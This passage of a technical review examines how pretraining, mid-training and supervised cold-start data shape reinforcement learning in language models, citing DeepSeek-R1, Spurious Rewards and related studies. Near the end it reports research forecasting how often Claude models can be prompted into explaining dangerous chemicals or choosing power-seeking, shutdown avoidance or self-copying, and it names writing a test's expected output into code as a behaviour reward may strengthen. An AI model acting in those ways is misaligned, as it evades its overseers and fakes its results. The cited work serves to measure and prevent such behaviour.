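| Worked answers in pretraining | After pretraining | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
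| Both collections | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the supervised data raised the baseline to 34.0, still below every model that had seen worked answers in pretraining. The large, varied collection helped much more in pretraining than the small, high-quality one, so variety and quantity seem to matter more than quality at that stage. The reverse was true in supervised training, where the three models with worked answers in pretraining averaged 45.0 with the high-quality collection and 31.5 with the large, varied one.

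The researchers then applied GRPO to the baseline and to the model pretrained on both collections. The baseline finished at 37.9 and the other at 56.7. On the same four mathematics tests, the gap shrank from 21.9 points before reinforcement learning to 18.8 after it, although Akter and colleagues say the advantage from pretraining grows at every later stage. The stronger model's average barely moved, from 64.7 to 64.8.

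The catch-up test also leaves the effect of timing uncertain. The models with worked answers in pretraining saw about 200 billion tokens of them before supervised training began, and doubling the much shorter supervised stage may not make up for that. A realistic amount of supervised training didn't close the gap, but the same tokens might have been just as useful if the models had seen them later.

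Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, isolate the effect of timing better by using one fixed set of worked solutions throughout. They use a form of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers and weights each correct one by 1/p, where p is the share of answers to that problem that are correct. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 8. The update has the same form as ordinary training on text, so a single batch can combine web pages, worked solutions and the model's own rollouts, and pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning no longer have to be separate stages.

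In the main experiment, a 124-million-parameter model learned to use clues to work out which floor each person in a building lives on. It trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and a 510-million-token set of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then introduced clues that combined familiar operations in new ways, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor".

The researchers trained some models on the solutions in a separate stage after pretraining, for one, two or four passes. For others, they mixed the solutions into roughly the last fifth of pretraining, for between a quarter of a pass and about four passes, and kept mixing some in during reinforcement learning. After the same number of reinforcement learning updates, the best mixed model beat the best staged model, including on puzzles with more people than any in training.

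The mixed models also benefited more from repeated data. The best mixed models were trained on the solutions about two or four times during pretraining. In the staged models, final accuracy was highest after two passes and lower after four.

Before reinforcement learning, the best staged model had been more accurate than any mixed model on puzzles of familiar size. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of Llama's last 30 billion tokens of mid-training appeared only after reinforcement learning. Akter and colleagues found that adding the high-quality collection to the varied one in pretraining helped only after supervised training. As with SkillFactory, scores measured before later training are therefore a poor guide to which data will help most after it.

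Staged training reached higher accuracy than mixing at intermediate compute budgets, so mixing is not always the best use of compute. The experiment also used a very small model and one kind of puzzle. Because mixing began only near the end of pretraining, neither this study nor that of Akter and colleagues shows that models need reasoning data from the beginning.

### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

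Mid-training also uses compute that could have gone to reinforcement learning. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues convert the cost of reinforcement learning into mid-training tokens:

T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of rollouts per problem, and L is the length of each rollout with its prompt. The factor of 5/3 arises because reinforcement learning takes about 10 operations per parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for ordinary training. Of those 10, two generate the token, two compare it with the reference model, and six update the weights. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one problem takes as much compute as mid-training on about 20,500 tokens, so 100 updates of 1,024 problems each take as much as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

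The researchers started from a model pretrained on problems with up to 10 operations. They divided a fixed budget in different ways between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both of which concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Allocating 80% of the budget to mid-training gave the best pass@1 on new problems of this length, while allocating 80% to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than those emphasized in either stage.

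Including some mid-training improved pass@1 at every budget, but did not always improve pass@128. Reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the longest problems at budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more. Mid-training in this experiment also relied on complete worked solutions, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. Developers who have few solutions would have to use more reinforcement learning.

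In chess, Shen and colleagues likewise found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. But for larger models, more pretraining often improved pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did, which seems to conflict with the pass@128 result. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on long problems when the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, but never raised pass@128 on problems within that range.

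### Costs in general ability and variety

Training on a narrow range of text can make a model forget other things. When Bansal and colleagues gave their models supervised training on mathematics, average scores on six general tests fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left these scores almost unchanged. But reinforcement learning can also do harm, as Sprague and colleagues found when they trained Qwen on Countdown alone.

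Mixing old and new data limits this forgetting. In the floor puzzles, models that saw the solutions during pretraining kept nearly the same general scores as a model that never saw them, while even the staged model that forgot least did worse. Adding general text during reinforcement learning also helped the model retain what it had learned in pretraining, but usually lowered its accuracy on the puzzles.

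Supervised training can also reduce the variety that reinforcement learning needs. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on school arithmetic, supervised training with one solution per problem raised pass@32, but reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while improving pass@1. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model improved both. Supervised training with about 23 different solutions per problem gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning from either starting point. Training on several solutions per problem therefore seems to preserve more variety than training on one, but the extra solutions are expensive to collect.

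Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a 760-million-parameter model and a more realistic mix of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, mid-training text made up between 0% and 5% of the tokens. The largest shares gave the best pass@16 in mathematics but slightly lower pass@1, and accuracy on coding tests fell. But when they later trained the models on coding, every version that had included mid-training text in the mathematics stage finished with higher accuracy than the staged one, and the 5% version did best. Stopping the mid-training text halfway through the mathematics stage also reduced the initial loss in coding.

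There is less evidence for agents. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 GRPO updates on two versions of a model, one with their mid-training and one without. The mid-trained version kept a lead of about two points on a test of fixing real software. On a test of working in a computer terminal, its pass@8 stayed at 45% to 46%, while the other version's fell from 46.1% to 39.3%. That drop is only six tasks in a single short run, and the researchers say the results don't show that mid-training increases what reinforcement learning can add.

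*MidTool* (2026), which prepares models to use software tools, compares longer reinforcement learning runs with and without mid-training. The mid-trained models earned reward faster at first, but the others nearly caught up by the end. The mid-trained models were still clearly better on three tests outside the training environment. Models that end up with similar rewards can therefore perform differently on tasks that reinforcement learning did not cover.

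## Choosing a reasoning style with supervised examples

A cold start uses far less data than mid-training, but a few thousand examples can change how a model reasons: how long it works before answering, whether it checks its results, and what language and tone it writes in. Reinforcement learning then refines this style, much of which the developer has already chosen by selecting the examples.

A cold start works quickly because the model can learn a style from supervised examples without first producing it itself. Suppose a model has two styles, A and B, and uses A with probability p. In the softmax model of behaviours, supervised training on examples of A raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − p, while reinforcement learning raises it in proportion to p times A's advantage. When p is 1%, the first quantity is 0.99 and the second is at most about 0.01. From that starting point, supervised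 training takes 2.8 units of training time to bring A to 50% of answers, while reinforcement learning takes 54 units, even if A always succeeds and B always fails.

### R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI built much of R1's cold-start data from the outputs of R1-Zero, a model it had trained without such data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand prompts and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, translated reasoning that mixed languages and added a summary of the main steps, because R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer.

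The developers wanted reasoning that starts by working out what the problem asks, includes reflection and verification, and is written in the first person. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". Their motive was mainly commercial, because users find such reasoning more engaging. They concede that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the lifelike tone comes from the developers' design choices. They also wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning.

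*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives scores after each stage. The final R1 also went through a second supervised stage, with about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
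|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Quality of chat answers (Arena-Hard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| AIME | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The base model scored 15.6% on AIME before R1-Zero's training, so training on a few thousand rewritten solutions was enough to pass on much of R1-Zero's gain. It also made the model much better at following instructions. The first round of reinforcement learning then improved mathematics, science and programming but hardly changed instruction-following.

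The original paper says that the cold start led to better performance than R1-Zero's, but the scores in the table are mixed. After the first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was better than R1-Zero at programming but worse on both mathematics tests and on science. The final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad and on science. DeepSeek-AI had skipped the cold start for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. R1's lower scores fit that suspicion, but they could also have other causes. R1 had a reward for keeping to one language, and its training took 41,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero.

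### Structure and content

DeepSeek-AI changed the tone, layout and language of its examples all at once, so we can't tell from R1 which features of an example matter. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature at a time, starting with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model that writes long, self-correcting answers. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the unaltered solutions raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%.

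Some alterations changed the content of the solutions. The researchers replaced digits with random ones, producing errors such as "1+1=3", or removed sentences with keywords such as "wait" and "but". Others changed the structure. The researchers used a language model to split each solution into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other solutions. The table gives the average score after training and, in brackets, the share of digits, keyword sentences or steps they altered.

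| Alteration | Small share | Larger share | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5% (20%) | 62.0% (70%) | 2.7% |
| Keyword sentences removed | 62.3% (20%) | 65.9% (50%) | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% (33%) | 57.2% (67%) | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% (33%) | 53.5% (67%) | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced | 63.7% (33%) | 52.0% (67%) | 44.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave 63.1%, close to the result with correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution is critical and that the content of individual steps matters little.

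A model can learn to use the vocabulary of reflection without learning to reflect. A model trained on examples with shuffled steps opened over 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. When two thirds of the steps were deleted instead, the trained model used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but it was less accurate than before training. Counting these words therefore wouldn't tell a developer whether a model had learned to reflect.

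"Minimal impact" is too strong. The model could barely solve anything when every digit in the examples was random, and altering only a third of the steps gave about the same scores as moderate damage to content. Differences of two or three points may also be noise, since removing a fifth of the keyword sentences did slightly more harm than removing all of them. A safer reading is that examples can still work with many local errors, as long as each step builds on the one before it. This agrees with the Countdown experiments, where wrong solutions worked about as well as correct ones as training examples before reinforcement learning, but solutions to a different question did not. Li and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning.

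Their other results suggest that the examples mostly bring out ability the model already has. Training only a small set of added weights worked about as well as updating the whole network. After training on 17,000 long solutions from R1, a model typically did about as well with one answer as it had before with the best of 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little.

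A badly chosen style can also lower accuracy. When the researchers trained the model on a similar number of short solutions from a public collection, its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on the long solutions instead raised it from 84.8% to 89.2%.

### Teaching self-checking first

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a cold start to teach a model one reasoning structure, then measured how reinforcement learning affected it. The model attempts a problem, checks its attempt, and repeats both steps until it judges an answer correct.

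The researchers sampled five of the model's own answers to each training problem. They combined these into examples with up to three wrong answers, each followed by a check that catches the mistake, and then a correct answer with a check that confirms it. They made the examples longer for problems the model often got wrong. Other language models wrote the checks, with instructions to test the answer, for instance by substituting it into the original statement, rather than solve the problem again.

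During supervised training, the wrong attempts stayed in the text, but only the checks, the final solution and the stopping marker counted towards the update. The model could therefore learn how to respond to a mistake without learning to make it.

Reinforcement learning then used about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the last answer was correct and −1 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

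| Model | Before training | After 3,100 to 4,600 examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% |

Self-checking probably accounts for only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's jump. The same model reached 80.2% after training on the same number of long solutions from QwQ, and its developers' instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. The model evidently had much of the ability already, and several kinds of examples could bring it out. Llama barely improved until reinforcement learning began. The main results also don't include a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so they don't show how much the examples added.

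Once Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the habit of checking its answers, reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong first answers that it went on to correct from 6.5% to 13.6%, and lowered the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones from 2.0% to 1.0%. Llama had learned from the examples to attempt a problem and check the result, and reinforcement learning adjusted how often it repeated this cycle. Before, it made about three attempts on the easiest problems and four on the hardest. Afterward, it made about two and five.

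Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding each check for being right. The checks were then 74.6% accurate, up from 66.5% when only the last answer was rewarded, but final accuracy on MATH500 was a point lower. Catching a mistake improves the final answer only if the model then finds the right one. Self-checking also transferred unevenly to other subjects. On a set of logic problems, the model caught 32% of its wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 29% after, although its overall accuracy rose from 58.1% to 61.6%.

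### The same reinforcement learning after different styles

To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to give one base model different cold starts and then train every version the same way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this with forward and backward reasoning, and only the version trained on both scored above about 60% on longer problems. The pattern held when they repeated the experiment with 13 numbers instead of 11.

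The mixed cold start helped less when the reinforcement learning problems were at most as long as those in the supervised data. In that setting, accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 60% for the mixed model, but fell from 57% to 48% for the forward-only model and from 25% to 18% for the backward-only model. The mixed model had learned to choose between its styles, but had not become much better at using either one on long problems. A model therefore seems to need varied examples to learn to choose a style, and harder problems to get better at using it.

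Reinforcement learning can also undo the benefit of a good cold start. At the usual learning rate, the mixed model ended with an average reward of 96% to 98% in all four settings tested. At five times that rate, three of the four runs ended between 51% and 54%, about the same as a model with only one style. Large early updates may have erased the other style before the model learned where it was useful, though the reward alone isn't enough to confirm this.

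### How too many examples narrow the choice

More supervised training makes the chosen style more common but also removes the alternatives. In the two-style example from the start of this section, A's logit keeps rising until B disappears. The table shows how A changes from its initial 1%.

| Share of answers in style A | Training time needed | Groups of eight rollouts that include B |
|---|---|---|
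| 50% | 2.8 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 57% |
| 99% | 54 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 505 | 0.8% |

At 90%, A is well established, and GRPO can still compare it with B in more than half of the groups. Training about seven times as long raises A to 99% and makes these comparisons rare. If B is the better style for some problems, reinforcement learning will then have few chances to reinforce it.

Keeping both styles doesn't necessarily require less training. If half of the examples use each style, the model fits them best by using each half of the time, so further passes over the examples don't eliminate either one. Those passes can still make the model's output less varied in other ways, such as by making it repeat the particular solutions it has seen. The times in the table are only illustrative, because a real network has no separate logit for each style.

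The most direct evidence comes from two experiments. In Song and colleagues' floor puzzles, final accuracy fell after extra passes. In Sprague and colleagues' Countdown experiment, it fell after training on the model's own correct answers. Both studies used small models and puzzles.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model after a large supervised stage. DeepSeek-AI trained smaller Qwen and Llama models for two or three passes on its 800,000 examples and found that reinforcement learning still produced significant further gains. Those examples covered many subjects and included several sampled solutions per reasoning prompt, which may have kept the models' outputs varied enough. The room for further gains therefore depends on how varied a model's rollouts are when reinforcement learning begins, and the number of supervised examples is a poor measure of that.

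### Which features last

Narrowing also affects which parts of a style remain. A feature that appears in every rollout stays even if it is useless, as subgoal setting may have been in Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments.

Features that do vary can change even when the developer doesn't want them to. DeepSeek-AI ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on the same cold-start data as R1. Without a reward for keeping to the language of the question, the model kept to it less and less as training went on. With that reward, it remained consistent but scored slightly lower in programming. Mixing languages may therefore have helped a little with some problems, in which case the outcome reward was pushing the model away from the style of the examples. R1's first-person voice did last, but its second supervised stage also asked for a conversational tone,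 so the voice can't be attributed to the cold start alone.

The model that writes the examples could also pass on unintended traits. Li and colleagues checked for this with QwQ, which follows instructions poorly, scoring 42.5% on IF-Eval against 78.7% for the Qwen model they were training. After training on 17,000 of QwQ's solutions, the Qwen model still scored 75.8%, so it had picked up QwQ's way of reasoning but little of this weakness. The Qwen model's score on school arithmetic in several languages fell further, from 42.3% to 33.0%, and QwQ itself scored only 19.1%. But training on solutions from R1 caused nearly the same drop, to 33.7%, which suggests the cause was something the two sets of examples had in common rather than a trait specific to QwQ.

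All of these solutions were about mathematics and programming, so QwQ's other habits had little chance to appear in them. The tests also measured abilities rather than dispositions such as honesty, and they came before any reinforcement learning. A trait that has no effect on reward could survive reinforcement learning as easily as R1's instruction-following did.

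## Predicting the outcome from samples of the starting model

Sampling a few thousand answers from a starting model takes a small fraction of the compute needed for a reinforcement learning run. If a developer could use those answers to predict which behaviours the reward would strengthen, they could correct the supervised data or the reward before starting the run. One possible way to make this prediction comes from the equations for competing behaviours, in which each behaviour's logit at first grows in proportion to its frequency times its advantage.

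### The procedure

1. Sample the starting model on the prompts it will train on, with the same template, temperature and length limit.
2. Label each rollout with the behaviours of interest, such as checking an answer or writing a test's expected output into the program.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that training will use. For each behaviour, record its frequency f and average reward r.
4. Subtract the average reward of all rollouts, r̄, and rank the behaviours by f × (r − r̄).

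The behaviour with the highest value should spread fastest at first, and behaviours with negative values should become rarer. A reward-neutral trait has a value near zero, so it should stay about as common as before. If the model can distinguish several kinds of prompt, each kind needs its own ranking, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt.

### Checking the forecast on three models

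In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) published figures that let us try this on real models. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to write the output itself. They measured how accurate several models were with and without code, then trained them with GRPO. The table adds how fast the equations predict the logit for code will change at the start of training if only correct answers earn a reward.

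| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Predicted change | What happened to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +0.075 | Rose to about 90%, then fell |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.016 | Fell |
| Olmo 2 7B after supervised training | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.004 | Fell |

The predicted direction is right at first for all three. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the rewards that changed the model's behavior, about 94% of the accuracy gain came from problems where it switched from code to prose.

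For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the forecast was right only early in training. Code became more common for about 15 updates, then declined as the model's prose solutions improved. After 150 updates, only 237 of its 500 answers contained code, fewer than at the start. Its accuracy was 78%, although neither style had been more than 61% accurate before training. The forecast uses a fixed accuracy for each style, so it could not have predicted the decline in code or the rise in accuracy. A developer can partly correct for this by sampling again during training and recalculating.

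These calculations use test questions instead of training prompts, and they concern one habit that is easy to label. The method also fails in some simple cases. It fits Zhao and colleagues' run in which a format that began at 28% beat one that began at 62%, but not their run in which the less accurate format won.

### When the reward is random

With random rewards, the procedure predicts no systematic change. If every rollout has a 50% chance of scoring 1, all behaviours earn 0.5 on average and every advantage is zero. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested format raised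 it by 13.8 points.

They suggest that the gains from random rewards come from GRPO's cap on updates. The cap restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so random pushes up and down no longer cancel out, and common behaviours become more likely. Without the cap, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though single runs sometimes did well or badly by chance.

Other tests confirm that the habit of writing code matters. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But the increased use of code explains less than half of Qwen's gain from training. If the accuracy of code and non-code answers had each stayed fixed, that increase would have raised its score only to about 59.5%.

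Random rewards generally didn't help models outside the Qwen family. Olmo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse. The Llama models and the Olmo 2 base model didn't use code in their answers, so training had no coding habit to amplify.

### The dispute over contamination

Qwen may also have improved because it had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

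Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They also found that the official chat template lowers the Qwen base model's score considerably. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model recovering the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting starting scores that differ from those in official releases or standardised tests.

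In forecasting, an error in the starting model's score looks just like an effect of training. The sampling step therefore has to use the training template.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports the contamination explanation, proposing that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether contamination explains everything, and says that none of its training problems come from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly answers the concern, which is mainly about contamination of the test problems. The paper also disputes Shao and colleagues' explanation. It attributes the gains to model strength, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

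Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against a purely Qwen-specific explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained checkpoints of Olmo 2 on synthetic arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint, from early in mid-training, began at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Results were erratic across twelve mid-training checkpoints, ranging from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

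In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. This training included no actual problems, so the model must have become better at using abilities it already had, perhaps just by writing answers more reliably.

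*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies use different prompts, models and caps. Shao and colleagues say in a revised abstract from February 2026 that large gains on Qwen can occur without "genuine capability improvements". Developers can train a copy of the model with random rewards as a useful control. If the copy improves almost as much as the model in the real run, the real reward explains little of the improvement.

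### How much a small sample can miss

The procedure can rank only behaviours that appear in the sample. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 samples, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in at most about 0.3% of rollouts, but can't rule out lower rates.

At a rate of 0.3%, a million rollouts would contain about 3,000 cases, enough for reward to have an effect. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters on more than 100 million rollouts, which would contain more than 300,000 cases at the same rate. A developer would need about 300 million samples without a single case, roughly three times the number of rollouts in the run, to bring the upper limit down to one expected case in a run of that size.

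Finding one case in 1,000 samples doesn't help much, because it is compatible with any rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The predicted growth is proportional to the rate, so it is uncertain by a factor of about 200, before counting the uncertainty in the behaviour's average reward.

The choice of prompts can make the problem worse. If a behaviour appears on only 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of those prompts, however many answers the developer draws per prompt. Qu's test problems missed Gemma's few successes on the training prompts in this way.

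A very rare behaviour may still be too rare for reward to strengthen. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses the number of groups expected to contain a success with a new action to predict whether reinforcement learning will teach that action in an artificial game. If 0.01% of samples succeed with the action and training uses 10,000 groups of eight samples, this number is about 8. The predictions were correct except near the threshold, where the outcome depended on luck because the actual number of such groups varies between runs. When the expected number is three, about one run in twenty has none.

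Successes under different rules of the game strengthened the same general habit, so in this setting the developer could add them together. But the threshold depended on the training setup. A curve fitted to thirteen setups predicted the result for a setup between the others, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviours

Researchers can get around the limits of small samples by measuring a behaviour's probability instead of counting how often it occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that never produced the behaviour in a few samples may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000, which researchers can sometimes calculate directly from the model's token probabilities.

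Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues give each probability p the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the sample, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the prompt's rarity on the other. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the line should continue beyond the sample.

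For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have a probability p of at least 0.1% of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% reduces −log p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each of the next two tenfold steps also reduces it by a third, −log p falls to about 2.05, so the most susceptible of 100,000 prompts would produce the behaviour about 13% of the time. During reinforcement learning, about two thirds of the groups of eight responses to that prompt would contain the behaviour, even though it was rare on every prompt in the sample.

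Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

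The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to make misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful.

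The method assumes that later prompts resemble those in the sample, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. They also studied models that stay the same, whereas each update in reinforcement learning changes the probabilities on which the method's estimates depend. A developer could still use it to estimate how often a rare behaviour would appear in the first updates.

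### Choosing a starting model by its expected accuracy

There is much more evidence on forecasting accuracy, but it concerns the slightly different question of how to choose between several starting models before training them all. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using hundreds of models and more than a million GPU hours. They gave models different supervised training, trained them with GRPO and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

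The model that scored best after supervised training was often not the best after reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples for eight passes instead of two gave better scores at first but worse final results. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but led to worse results than training on a random selection. In one set of Llama models, accuracy after supervised training explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy.

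Kang and colleagues tested two alternatives, pass@64 and held-out loss. Held-out loss measures how poorly the model predicts worked solutions it hasn't trained on, so it reveals overtraining. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Difference in supervised training | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
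| Amount and repetition | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of examples. A model may predict the held-out solutions better just because they resemble its training data. Loss worked here only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, so the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' warning about cross-entropy.

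Predicting a model's final score is harder than ranking models, and a developer first has to run reinforcement learning on some of the models to calibrate the forecast. Kang and colleagues used half of their models for this. Among the remaining models, when the amount of supervised training varied, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation in final accuracy for Llama models but only 57% for Mistral models.

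The rankings also leave out Qwen3-4B, the third model family tested. Supervised training substantially improved its initial score, but its final result stayed about the same or got worse. So the predictors work well when supervised training makes a clear difference to the outcome, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

Bansal and colleagues also found that, across their pretraining checkpoints, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards. They suggest measuring pass@k beforehand as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will help.

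A test that needs even less compute measures how varied the model's next-token choices are. Aphale and Liu (2026) measure this by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of every token. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, they recommend rejecting a starting model whose average entropy is below 0.18 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), roughly the entropy of a choice between one token at 95.6% probability and another at 4.4%.

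Two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, went through between 1 and 5.8 passes of supervised training on the same 5,000 problems, then 400 updates of GRPO. With more supervised training, Qwen's accuracy rose and its entropy fell to 0.12, but the best pass@10 it later reached during reinforcement learning dropped from 80.6% to 48.1%. By update 200, only 2% of an overtrained Qwen model's attempts succeeded, so about 85% of its groups of eight attempts contained no success. DeepSeek's entropy never fell below 0.185, and its checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning.

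Aphale and Liu also propose stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between updates 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the run's compute. Adding an entropy bonus or smoothing the labels during reinforcement learning did not rescue a model that had already collapsed.

Only two models support the 0.18 threshold, and it lies just below DeepSeek's lowest value, so a third model could easily need a different one. Aphale and Liu say that entropy is a better predictor than accuracy, but the correlations with the best pass@10 were +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore at least as informative in this sample, if the developer knew to prefer lower accuracy. That preference would be wrong for DeepSeek, and Kang and colleagues' results show that it would often be wrong elsewhere.

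Mao and colleagues found that the starting score did not predict how much two Olmo 2 checkpoints would improve. Both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems at first, but after the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The starting score counts only one answer per problem, so pass@k might have distinguished the checkpoints.

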